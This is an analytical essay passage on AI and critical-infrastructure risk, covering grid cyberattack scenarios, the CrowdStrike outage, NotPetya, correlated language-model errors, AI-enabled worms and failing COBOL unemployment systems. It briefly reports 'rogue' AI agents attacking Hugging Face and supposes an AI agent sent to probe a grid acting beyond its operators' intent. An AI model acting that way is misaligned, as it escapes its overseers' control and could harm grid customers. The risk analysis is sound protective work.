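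GovAI found no single narrow technical bottleneck on either path, which makes it harder for AI to transform the attack by excelling at one task. If an attack consists of ten equally laborious tasks, a model that makes one of them effortless removes a tenth of the work, while a model that doubles the speed of all ten removes half.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) describes a method for finding bottlenecks in past attacks, including the 2015 attack on Ukraine. Experts estimated how many days of work and how much money each phase would take for a Google security specialist of median skill without AI tools. If one phase accounts for most of the total, a model that reduces the time or money it takes could change who is able to carry out the attack. The estimates provide a numerical baseline for judging what AI adds, but they are weak evidence because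 only one or two experts reviewed each case.

According to GovAI's analysis, the constraint on an attacker is the operational capacity to coordinate diverse skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. E-ISAC and SANS had singled out a similar capacity as the main strength of the attackers in the Ukrainian case, but those attackers targeted only three companies.

Some experts have put the number of targets much lower. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) mentions a scenario in which disrupting just nine transformers causes widespread outages. The two figures need not conflict. A few well-chosen failures might start a wide blackout in bad conditions, but many more would probably be needed to sustain it for a week.

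### The comparison in service-hours

If all 225,000 Ukrainian customers had been without power for the full six hours reported at one company, the 2015 attack would have cost 1.35 million service-hours. GovAI's scenario comes to

100 million people × 168 hours = 16.8 billion service-hours,

which is some 12,000 times as much. GovAI's own description is "four orders of magnitude" more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record, which agrees.

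The comparison mixes customers with people. At 2.5 people per customer, about 560,000 Ukrainians lost power, and the ratio falls to roughly 5,000. But six hours is an upper bound on how long the power was out, and if the average was nearer three hours, the ratio doubles to about 10,000. The two corrections nearly cancel, and no plausible numbers would make the two outages similar in size.

The US scenario differs from the Ukrainian attacks mostly in how many people lose power. It involves about 440 times as many people as there were Ukrainian customers affected, and it lasts 28 times as long. The number of people affected depends on coordination, whereas the duration depends more on how quickly the defenders recover.

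The 2003 blackout makes GovAI's scenario look less remote, because the North American grid has already failed on something approaching this scale, though by accident and with no one working to stop the repairs. At most 4.8 billion service-hours were lost in 2003, so the scenario is at least three and a half times as large. If the average outage in 2003 lasted a day, the scenario is 14 times as large.

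The ratio of 12,000 is better evidence of how far the scenario lies outside experience than of how difficult the attack would be. The attack would not necessarily be 12,000 times as difficult, because in a cascade the grid's own protection equipment does most of the disconnecting, so the damage is not proportional to the effort. The lack of comparable experience also limits Halstead's base-rate argument, since two outages of a few hours are weak evidence about the odds of an attack thousands of times larger.

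### Could AI agents do the coordinating?

Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, make the most direct case that AI could supply the missing capacity. They agree that cyberattacks have so far been temporary, reversible and hard to time. They attribute this to the limits of human teams, which can study only so many targets, sustain only so many operations at once and replace their tools only so fast. Attackers can also lose access without warning when a utility installs a routine software update. They argue that an AI system could monitor hundreds of targets continuously, detect each change and look for another way in.

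Bahrami and colleagues also respond to the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, who argues that speed, intensity and control trade off against one another in cyber operations. An attacker who hurries has less control, and one who wants a large effect must go slowly. Bahrami and colleagues think AI eases this trade-off but leave open whether it removes it.

A simple probability calculation strengthens their case. Suppose an attack needs 50 substations to fail together, and each attempt has an independent 90 per cent chance of success. An attacker who tries exactly 50 has about a 0.5 per cent chance of succeeding (0.9 to the 50th power). An attacker who tries 60 and needs any 50 to fail has about a 97 per cent chance. A human team may struggle to prepare the ten spare targets, but they might add only a modest cost for software that can run as many copies as its owner will pay for.

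But every extra target is another chance to be caught. Suppose each of the 60 intrusions has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered during the months of preparation. The chance that all of them stay hidden is then under 5 per cent. One discovery need not end the operation, but utilities share warnings, and a search at one may expose the intruders at the rest. So AI would have to make intrusions stealthier or preparation much shorter, as well as increase the number of targets. Agents may help an attacker most by speeding up the attack, which leaves less time for discovery.

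An attacker can also avoid the need for coordination by finding something that many targets share. Bahrami and colleagues list an attack in October 2021 that disabled about 80 per cent of Iran's more than 4,300 petrol stations by destroying their payment systems. A second attack in December 2023 disabled about 70 per cent of them, although Iran had had two years to improve its defences. Bahrami and colleagues attribute both attacks to Israel and treat the second as evidence that cyberattacks are becoming repeatable. But the first came before the current generation of AI agents. Thousands of stations presumably failed together because they relied on common systems. Grids are more varied, which is one reason a blackout on GovAI's scale would need so many separate intrusions.

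AI agents' capabilities are changing quickly. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) said that AI could automate a growing share of a cyberattack but could not yet carry one out autonomously. It called AI's effect on the overall scale and severity of attacks uncertain. By the summer the first judgement looked dated. The AI Safety Newsletter covered an attack by rogue OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and attackers had also used AI in intrusions at water utilities. Neither is the same as a synchronised attack on a grid. Thapa and colleagues' point about access to the target and knowledge of the physical process still applies, separately at each of the dozens or hundreds of sites. But it is not safe to assume that only people can coordinate such an attack.

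Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use agents too, but argue that attackers keep the advantage for now. An attacker needs only one of the many ways in that a defender must guard, and can deploy a new tool without the audits and purchasing rules that slow a utility down. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security, adds that the strongest AI systems are expensive to run, so a utility may be unable to afford them across its whole network, while an attacker can concentrate the same spending on a few weak points. This argument is weaker for an attack that needs hundreds of targets, because the attacker must also spread its spending widely.

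Delayed restoration is the harder part of the case to make. Bahrami and colleagues propose comparing how fast an attacker can do harm with how fast the victim can recover, and they argue that an AI-run campaign could outpace recovery and hold a grid down for weeks. That could work where recovery depends on computers, but it works much less well where workers can operate substation equipment by hand, as Ukraine's recoveries required. Bahrami and colleagues also surveyed the record and found no complete example of an AI-enabled campaign on a strategic scale.

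Utilities and governments also have a coordination problem, which could help an attacker. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, is the national coordinator in a major cyberattack but lacks clear authority to direct other parts of government. The group that is supposed to bring them together is informal, and the attack might disrupt the communications it would use. CSIS recommends setting up a physical operations centre in advance. MISO had the same problem on a smaller scale in 2003, when it lacked authority over FirstEnergy.

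### Retaliation

GovAI thinks the most capable states may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack, but that the prospect of retaliation or escalation appears to restrain them outside active conflict. It therefore finds AI's effect on these states unclear, since an attack that takes fewer resources is no more attractive if the main deterrent is retaliation or escalation.

Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that the United States would respond to a major attack, and not only in cyberspace. If a government expects the harm from retaliation to be 50 times the benefit it hopes to gain, attacking makes sense only if the chance of being identified and punished is below one in 50.

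*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AI might weaken this restraint by making attacks harder to trace. But a government that blacked out 100 million people would be taking an enormous risk by counting on staying anonymous. Only a few states could plausibly carry out such an attack at present, and the victim might act without perfect proof. If AI gave many more groups this ability, there would be more suspects, and deterrence would weaken even if attacks were no harder to trace than they are now.

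China's behaviour fits the idea that fear of retaliation deters attacks, but doesn't prove it. According to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, there is strong evidence that China has gained access to US energy systems, but none of these intrusions has caused an outage. China may be holding back because it fears retaliation, or because it is saving its access for a war.

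War removes much of the restraint on attackers. According to CSIS, US Cyber Command reportedly switched power off and on in Venezuela in January 2026 to support the capture of Nicolás Maduro. The power cut in Caracas was brief, and special forces carried out the capture. Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine in 2022 are better evidence of what attackers can do. Russia was already at war and had little reason to hold back, yet Bahrami and colleagues describe its attacks on Ukrainian energy and communications as limited in scale and followed by quick recovery. Since fear of retaliation cannot explain this, the likely reasons are that such attacks are difficult and that Russia had missiles, which destroy equipment more reliably.

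The threat of retaliation also does not deter accidents. Axios raises the possibility that a state could cause an outage by losing control of an AI agent. An agent sent to gather information about a grid might take an action its operators didn't intend. A single mistake seems unlikely to cause a week-long national blackout, for the same reason that deliberate attacks have not, but the victim might respond to it as an act of war.

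Terrorists and criminals with less to lose are harder to deter, and they are limited mainly by their ability. GovAI argues that a model good enough to let low-skilled attackers cause a $100 billion blackout would probably create more serious risks elsewhere. It therefore considers the scenario a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed around it. This argument is about when AI developers should add safeguards, and it doesn't establish how likely such a blackout is.

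### The smaller attack

GovAI thinks a $10 billion grid attack would be qualitatively easier and may give developers a more useful threshold. At the rate implied by the larger scenario, about $6 per person per hour, $10 billion corresponds to 10 million people without power for a week or 70 million for a day. That figure is also the top of the range of US cost estimates for the 2003 blackout. An attacker would have to deliberately cause roughly the same disruption that trees and computer failures in Ohio caused in 2003, but would not have to keep 100 million people without power for days afterwards.

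Deterrence is weaker at this scale too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes an attacker who wants the option of cutting off part of the US grid during a crisis, doing billions of dollars of damage without provoking "unequivocal retaliation". The modelled attack removes 3 to 5 gigawatts of demand and leaves about one million customers without power. By the Dragos and Brattle estimate, an outage of that size costs about $390 million a day, so it would have to last about five days to reach even $2 billion, unless damaged equipment or indirect losses added to the total. Customers would by then have lost 120 million service-hours, some 90 times the upper estimate for Ukraine in 2015, which is a very large increase but much smaller than the 12,000-fold increase in GovAI's scenario.

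New equipment may shorten the step further. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) quotes Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting US undersecretary of energy, as saying the grid offers adversaries a larger target as it expands to keep up with the AI race. Batteries International reports modelling by Gridlock, a security firm, in which a coordinated attack on the batteries that support the Texas grid does between $12 billion and $65 billion of damage. Security firms have a commercial interest in large estimates, and a range that wide mostly reflects uncertainty. But large batteries respond quickly and take instructions remotely, and if many of them use the same control software, a single flaw could let an attacker target them with much less coordination.

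Attackers have now caused outages that last days rather than hours, but only at single sites. In July 2026 an intrusion that the AI Safety Newsletter links to Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for four days. The Washington Free Beacon opinion article *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* argues for alarm, but describes the plant as relatively minor and the intrusion as fairly unsophisticated. Grid operators plan for the loss of one such plant, but not for the loss of dozens at once.

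## The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 and the risk of shared software

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to software from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines, hospitals, banks and government offices in dozens of countries lost systems they relied on. This was a common-mode failure, in which the same fault crashed each computer directly rather than spreading from one to the next. The outage was accidental, but it showed how many organisations a single shared product can affect. An attacker who wants to stop hundreds of organisations at once must either break into each one or find something they all use.

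### How one file crashed the machines

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of intrusion. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early in startup to catch malware that starts before other programs. A serious error in the kernel crashes the whole computer.

The company updated Falcon in two ways. It released new versions of the program to its own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent detection rules, which are small data files describing suspicious behaviour, to all customers at once so that Falcon could keep up with new attacks.

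According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the error began in February 2024 with a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first four rules released all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the program never had to look up the missing value.

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which needed a real value in the 21st field. An automatic checker had approved that rule because the checker was also designed for a program that would supply 21 values. When Falcon tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, it read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company had relied on a stress test from March, the checker, and the success of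 the earlier rules.

As in the accidents Perrow describes, several small flaws combined, and the software that failed was there for protection. But the outage hardly qualifies as a normal accident in his strict sense, because CrowdStrike had left out simple precautions. Loading the new rule on a few Windows machines before release would very probably have exposed the fault. A staged release would also have contained it. If CrowdStrike had stopped after sending the rule to 1 per cent of the machines that eventually crashed, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

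Falcon contains machine-learning models, but CrowdStrike describes the faulty rules as separate from them, so the outage would have happened the same way without AI.

### Why recovery needed people

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Withdrawing it protected computers that had been off or disconnected, but did little for those that crashed each time they started. Someone had to go to each of these computers, start it in safe mode (a reduced version of Windows that loads few programs), delete the file and restart.

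*Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes the recovery at ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in rural North Carolina. The first reports of crashes came at 1:30 a.m. local time, three minutes after CrowdStrike had withdrawn the faulty file, and the executive on call did not hear of them for another two hours. ECU counted 8,647 crashes across about 14,500 devices. Most machines recovered after a restart or two, presumably because they fetched the corrected file before the faulty one took effect, but 729 needed hands-on repair. Staff phoned every ward manager to find the broken machines and put sticky notes on the ones already reported.

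ECU closed its last command centre about 30 hours after the first reports. The organisation was partly lucky, because the update arrived around midnight, when many of the servers that deliver patient records were idle and so did not crash. Dennis and colleagues work for ECU, so they were assessing their own employer when they judged the disruption minimal. Still, 729 repairs are far fewer than 8,647, and ECU had 26 informatics staff to send out, who could manage them in a day.

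Worldwide recovery took longer. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 per cent of the company's Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July. Those percentages include computers that never crashed, so those that did must have recovered more slowly than the figures suggest.

### Who paid for it

Hospitals are the best-documented case. Tully, Rao and colleagues had been scanning hospital networks from the internet to detect ransomware, and on 19 July they detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, 2025). Of 1,098 services that went down, 239 dealt directly with patients, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. Most detected disruptions ended within six hours, but about 8 per cent lasted more than two days. External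 network scans cannot show whether staff found a way around the problem or whether any patient was harmed.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimates that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Claims Journal (2024) puts the losses at $1.938 billion for health care and $1.149 billion for banking, and Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) adds about $860 million for airlines. Together, these sectors bore nearly three-quarters of the loss. Airlines lost the most per company, $143 million on average, compared with $6 million for manufacturers. The figures are rough because Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages, produced them from a model within days. They also exclude smaller firms and the knock-on losses of other companies' customers.

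The update did extensive damage even though it reached less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Microsoft attributes this to CrowdStrike's use by many enterprises that run critical services. CrowdStrike had only about 15 per cent of the market for security software, yet the outage hit every airline in the Fortune 500, so market share is a poor guide to the harm a shared component can do.

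The outage affected software companies only lightly, because most of their cloud servers run Linux, which the update did not affect. Parametrix monitors more than 6,000 of these companies and counted 700 that reported an interruption that day, compared with about 300 on a normal working day and more than 1,000 during some earlier cloud failures. Running Linux protected these companies better than a second Windows machine would have.

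This was an outage by the definition used here, because repairs began within hours and hospitals could fall back on paper. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* describes clinicians at the Boston hospital group writing down patient information by hand, which the group otherwise practises in drills.

### NotPetya

Seven years earlier, attackers used shared software to do far more lasting damage. NotPetya, the malware behind the $10 billion loss that Halstead cited, first spread in June 2017 through a compromised software update, according to Business Knowledge's *Maersk's NotPetya Meltdown*. It then copied itself from computer to computer using attack code that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked two months before the attack, according to Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the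 Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026). NotPetya was partly a common-mode failure, since its victims had the same flaw, and partly a cascade, since each infected machine attacked others. Its makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, but it hit companies around the world.

One of them was Maersk, the largest container shipping company. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications, which took ten days. Supply Chain Dive reported that he thought such a job would normally take six months. In the meantime Maersk ran essentially without IT. Staff coordinated ships and cargo manually, and volume fell by only 20 per cent. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* puts the cost at $250 million or more.

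Snabe was praising his own company, but Maersk did have a manual fallback that worked for ten days. The company was also lucky. The newsletter Business Knowledge credits the rebuild to one uninfected domain controller in Ghana. A domain controller is a server that stores a network's user accounts and decides who may log in. Without that copy, Maersk would have had to recreate the accounts some other way before its staff could use the new machines.

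CrowdStrike's update destroyed no data, and deleting one file repaired an affected computer. Yet Parametrix estimates that the Fortune 500 alone lost more than half as much as the NotPetya attack cost worldwide. The two figures come from different methods, so the comparison is rough, but a mistake in a shared product can evidently cost about as much as a very destructive attack.

### The arithmetic of common-mode failure

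Suppose a region has ten essential services, each of which fails on 1 per cent of days for unrelated reasons. The chance that all ten fail on a given day is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰,

or about once in 270 million billion years. Now suppose all ten install the same component, which fails on 0.1 per cent of days and takes the service down with it. All ten then fail together about once in 1,000 days, or every 2.7 years, even though the component is ten times as reliable as the services themselves. Each operator would barely notice the change, since its own failures rise only from 1 per cent of days to 1.1 per cent.

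Operators buy shared components because they are useful, so a fairer example would assume that the component also halves each service's other failures, to 0.5 per cent of days. Each service then fails on about 0.6 per cent of days instead of 1 per cent, and the region's total loss falls by 40 per cent. But the region still loses all ten services together every 2.7 years. A product can therefore lower the average loss while making a collapse more likely, and no single operator would see the danger in its own records.

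Real services are never fully independent, because they share weather, electricity and suppliers. The figure of 10⁻²⁰ is therefore far too low, and one more shared component changes the risk less than the example suggests. A joint failure lasting one day is also not a collapse, though repair may take longer when every operator needs the same supplier's help at once.

The obvious remedy is to use more than one supplier. If five services use one product and five use another, and each product fails independently on one day in 1,000, all ten services fail together once in a million days, or about every 2,700 years. However, one group of five or the other fails about every 500 days. If the two products share a hidden flaw, so that half the time when one fails the other does too, all ten services go down every 2,000 days, or five and a half years, and most of the protection is lost. FirstEnergy's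 backup server in 2003 was an extreme case of a shared flaw, because it took over the main server's stalled alarm program.

### When the repair depends on the failed system

Many companies encrypt their computers with BitLocker, a Windows feature that protects the data on a lost or stolen machine. Starting an encrypted computer in safe mode can require a recovery key, and TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reported that the July 2024 outage itself kept some organisations from getting their keys. The Register quoted an anonymous administrator whose keys were in a service that staff couldn't log in to. That is weak evidence about any one company, but *BitLocker Recovery Issues Revealed During CrowdStrike Outage* (Miller, 2024) also found that organisations without a plan for their keys faced an expensive hands-on recovery. On 20 July CrowdStrike published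 a way to reach safe mode without the key, which independent researchers had already been sharing.

Facebook had a purer case of the same problem on 4 October 2021. Its DNS servers, which tell the rest of the internet where to find Facebook, were set to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the company's data centres. That is sensible when one location has a fault. But when Facebook's whole internal network went down, all the locations withdrew, and nobody could reach the servers even though they still worked.

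The engineers then found that many of their diagnostic tools also needed DNS. Facebook (2021) explained that its out-of-band network, a separate connection for emergencies, was down too, so it sent people to the data centres. Engadget reported that physical security slowed them, because Facebook had made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify. The outage lasted from shortly before noon Eastern time until the evening.

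In both years the obstacle was a protective measure that worked as intended, but in circumstances its designers had not planned for. To avoid this, operators can keep copies of keys and instructions somewhere they can reach without a network, and practise recovery with the usual systems switched off.

AI could create another dependence of this kind. Suppose a water utility's engineers diagnose faults with an AI assistant that runs in a distant data centre. A fault in the utility's internet connection or login system would cut them off from the assistant they need to diagnose it. If a regional failure leads hundreds of utilities to consult the same assistant at once, the assistant may slow down for all of them. A small model on a local machine with its own power supply would avoid both problems, though it would probably be less capable.

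### Do different models make different mistakes?

A language model shared by many operators can fail in two ways. The provider's service can go down, as in an ordinary cloud outage. Every customer then loses the model, but those with a working fallback can keep operating until it returns. The model can also keep running and give many operators the same bad advice. Unlike the faulty CrowdStrike update, bad advice doesn't crash computers, so the mistake may spread widely before anyone suspects it.

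Buying different models from different companies would solve the second problem if the models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using several hundred models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random picks.

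Changing supplier reduced shared errors only slightly. Two models from the same company agreed on errors more often than models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differed. Kim and colleagues cite concurrent work by Goel and colleagues (2025) that also found more similar mistakes among more capable models.

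Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which better shows how shared errors affect a whole system. Each employer used a model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of that is legitimate, since a weak applicant should do badly everywhere, but the employers' rankings were clearly not independent, even though they used different models.

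It is uncertain how far this applies to a control room. Exam questions often have one tempting wrong answer that people also choose, so random choice is a weak baseline. Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared models with people and found that the models' answers were much more alike, but the tasks were creative ones. The models in these studies are also older than those an operator would install today.

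Models' errors can also become more similar even as the models share fewer of them. If two models are wrong on the same 20 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of those, they share a wrong answer on 12 per cent of all questions. If two better models are wrong on the same 5 per cent and give the same wrong answer to 80 per cent of those, the figure falls to 4 per cent. The better models are plainly preferable for routine work, but the concern is a rare situation that none of them handles well, which Sharma and Pursiainen expect to coincide with a crisis.

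So Thapa and colleagues' concern about many operators depending on one model may apply even where the operators have chosen different ones. Counting suppliers understates the overlap, since one public leaderboard lists more than 2,000 models but many of them share a base design. CrowdStrike's 15 per cent also suggests that a model provider could pose a risk without dominating the market, if its customers included most of the operators in one sector. The risk depends at least as much on what the model does. A model that controls pumps at 20 utilities is more dangerous than one that drafts maintenance reports at 500.

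### Using AI to vary and test software

AI could also make software less uniform. Suppliers sell everyone the same program partly because writing a second one costs about as much as writing the first. If a model could write the second cheaply, a supplier could run both versions, and a flaw in one would not affect customers using the other. But models seem to write rather uniform code. Kim and colleagues cite a finding by Wu and colleagues (2024) that one model's code varied less than the code it had learned from, and that changing the prompt or the model's settings did not help. Two versions from one model may therefore contain the same mistake. Using a second model would only partly solve this, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

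AI looks more promising for testing. A model reviewing CrowdStrike's new rule type might well have caught the mismatch between 21 inputs in one place and 20 in another, or written a test with a real value in every field. It could check every update this way, including small ones that nobody has time to examine. CrowdStrike has since added such tests and an automatic count of the inputs, neither of which required AI. The case for AI is that it might find mismatches that nobody has thought to test for.

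An AI tester can share a blind spot with whoever wrote the code, as CrowdStrike's checker did when it was built to expect 21 inputs. Kim and colleagues found a similar weakness when they used one model to grade another. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. Running the update on real computers avoids this problem, since a crash fails the test regardless of the AI's verdict. AI review is therefore a useful addition to trial machines and staged release, but a poor substitute for them.

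### Worms

AI may matter more for deliberate attacks on shared software than for accidents. GovAI found no single technical bottleneck in a huge attack on the grid, but Halstead and Righetti, also at GovAI, think there is one in making a destructive worm, which is malware that spreads by itself. The bottleneck is what they call an elite exploit, a method of attack that needs no action by the victim, gives the attacker extensive control, and works on widely used software. They judge this part much harder than everything else involved in making a worm. Attackers have little else to coordinate, since the worm finds its own targets.

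There is some historical evidence for this. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security then made such attacks too difficult for most people, and states carried out the recent major ones. The 2017 NSA leak was an accidental test of what happens when elite exploits become public. Two major worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, followed within two months.

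In 2025 Halstead and Righetti asked security experts and skilled forecasters what would happen if an AI model let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They told respondents to assume that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards. The median estimate of the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and Halstead and Righetti treat the results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

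The median forecaster expected AI to reach that level around 2029, and the median expert around 2031. Both dates now look late, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which came after the survey was designed, was much better at developing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti do not think their condition has been met, because nobody had released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards when they wrote. But they find it hard to rule out that such a version would meet it.

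Their report also complicates Halstead's 2025 base-rate argument. WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage, but an accidental kill switch stopped it after seven hours. Halstead and Righetti estimate that with modest changes to the code, either worm could have done damage on the order of $100 billion. Past losses therefore partly reflect attackers' mistakes and restraint, which would be less dependable if there were more attackers.

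AI would cause more failures to start, by a route attackers have used for decades. Whether a worm could cause a collapse is less clear. Dollar losses don't measure how long people go without water or power, and Maersk kept most of its cargo moving after losing its computers. A utility whose physical equipment still works might also keep supplying its customers, provided its staff can run the equipment by hand and the worm has not reached the control systems.

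Halstead and Righetti also asked about giving vetted defenders access to a new model four months before its general release. The median respondent expected this to reduce the risk, though several doubted that four months would be enough. The head start helps only if operators install the resulting patches in time. But installing them quickly conflicts with the staged release that would have contained CrowdStrike's mistake, because the remaining machines stay open to attack while the supplier watches the first 1 per cent for trouble.

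## US unemployment systems in 2020: old software that few people could repair

ECU Health recovered from the CrowdStrike outage, and Maersk from NotPetya, because they had staff who knew how to rebuild their systems. A common argument holds that fewer people understand each part of critical systems as the systems grow more complex and specialists retire. On this argument, failures last longer, until one becomes permanent because nobody can repair it.

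The argument predates today's AI, and US unemployment systems in the spring of 2020 are a good test of it. States suddenly had to pay benefits to millions of people, and more than half of the states relied on programs written in COBOL, a language from 1959. New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, appealed for volunteers who could still write it.

### The surge of claims

In the week ending 21 March 2020, new claims passed the previous weekly record of 695,000, and they stayed above it for the rest of the year. Congress also changed the rules, opening benefits to gig workers and the self-employed, extending them by 13 weeks and adding $600 a week. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026) describes crashing websites, overloaded call centres and months of delay.

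The old software also affected national policy. Many in Congress wanted to replace a larger share of each person's lost wages, but they knew state systems would take too long to reprogram. Congress chose a flat $600 a week instead, and the median recipient ended up with more than their old job had paid.

Wisconsin's system fits the premise about growing complexity. It had about 8.6 million lines of code, which programmers had extended and patched for 50 years. Staff had to handle every claim the software rejected. Rejections rose from 50,000–100,000 a year to more than 250,000 in 2020, and the unit that handled them grew from 16 people to 140. In June the state was still working through claims from March.

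JPMorgan Chase's *Consumption Effects of Unemployment Insurance during the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that households that received benefits soon after losing a job kept up their spending relative to people still in work, but spending fell by 20 per cent among those who waited two months. Some families clearly ran out of savings while they waited. Even in the worst months, though, about three-quarters of first payments arrived within 70 days, so this was a severe outage rather than a collapse. The payment figure leaves out people who never managed to file a claim.

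### What the old systems cost

Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, compared the 28 states that still used COBOL for unemployment benefits with the 22 that had replaced it. Card spending fell everywhere when the pandemic began, but from 13 March to the end of 2020 it fell by 2.8 percentage points more in the COBOL states.

COBOL states lean Democratic, and their residents stayed at home more, so they would probably have spent less whatever software their states used. The raw gap in spending was 4.1 points, which fell to 2.8 when Navarrete adjusted for how each state voted in 2016. Further adjustments, including for poverty, education and unemployment, reduced it to between 2.4 and 2.6. Votes are only a rough measure of caution about the virus, so some of the remaining gap may still be unrelated to the software.

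Navarrete estimates the cost at $40 billion or more in lost output. An earlier version of the same paper, Brookings' *COBOLing together UI benefits*, gave $105 billion, and that figure still circulates. The measured effect on spending is 2.8 points in both versions, but the new estimate counts only the 121 days from April to July when the $600 supplement was in force. At the same daily rate, the 294 days from 13 March to the end of the year would come to about $97 billion, so most of the apparent fall seems to come from the shorter period.

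Replacing the software would have cost far less than the estimated loss. Wisconsin later signed a contract worth up to $16.5 million to modernise its system. At that maximum price, 28 such contracts would cost $462 million, a little over 1 per cent of the loss. This assumes the projects stay within budget, which large software projects often don't.

The old COBOL systems account for only roughly a tenth of the very late payments in the second half of 2020. Before the pandemic, fewer than 2.5 per cent of first payments came more than 70 days late, both in states that used COBOL and in states that didn't. From July to October 2020, at least 20 per cent did in both groups. Navarrete finds that COBOL added 2.1 percentage points to the share of very late payments, which averaged 18.7 per cent from June to December. The true effect may be larger, because the data start only once someone has managed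 to file a claim, and filing was probably harder in the COBOL states.

### Was COBOL to blame?

Mar Hicks, a historian of technology, argued in *Built to Last* (2020) that the public had wrongly blamed COBOL. In New Jersey, the website where people applied for benefits failed, while the COBOL programs behind it kept running. The website used Java, a much newer language. Hicks's essay appeared in an issue of the magazine Logic. According to The Maintainers' *Logic magazine n°11*, the articles in that issue described COBOL as a scapegoat for bad management and lost knowledge.

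A New Jersey official told WHYY, in *Why N.J. wants coders fluent in a 60-year-old language*, that the difficulty was handling the volume of claims rather than COBOL itself, and the state said it already had employees who knew the language. Ad Hoc's *The problem might not be COBOL* (2020) reports that the state hired no COBOL developers in the end. Yet Larson (2026), in the WIRED column *Don't Inhale*, still repeats the story that the state had run out of programmers, along with the $105 billion figure.

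Florida's problems are hard to blame on COBOL, because the state had already moved off it. IT Jungle (2020) notes that auditors had been warning about Florida's systems since 2015 and described the unemployment website as a mess in 2019. The Nebraska Office of the CIO's *Legacy Attitudes* (2021) blames years of neglected maintenance across the states, and argues that a system becomes a legacy system when it can no longer do its job, whatever its age.

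Hicks and Navarrete can both be right. Before 2020, states that used COBOL had a smaller share of very late payments than other states. A small staff could keep their systems reliable as long as the rules and the number of claims stayed roughly the same, but rewriting the rules within weeks took many more people who knew the code. Navarrete uses COBOL as a marker for antiquated systems in general, including clumsy websites and old mainframes, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of the language itself.

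The shortage of programmers was real, though less dramatic than the governor's appeal suggested. Navarrete reports that several states needed COBOL programmers at once and could not find enough. Some programmers came out of retirement. Michigan Public (2020) interviewed the 78-year-old head of the COBOL Cowboys, who kept a list of 350 veteran programmers to call in a crisis. This fits the claim that expertise had become scarce and that failures lasted longer as a result. But the states did eventually pay benefits, which doesn't fit the claim that such failures become permanent.

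### The federal government's oldest systems

Federal agencies have the same problem, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits them for Congress. GAO's *Information Technology*, published in July 2025, reviewed 69 legacy systems and identified the 11 most in need of replacement. These 11 are between 23 and 60 years old, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. Eight use outdated programming languages, four have unsupported hardware or software, and seven have known security flaws. Both Treasury systems on the list depend on COBOL and assembly language (instructions close to those the processor executes), and GAO warns that fewer and fewer people have the skills to support them.

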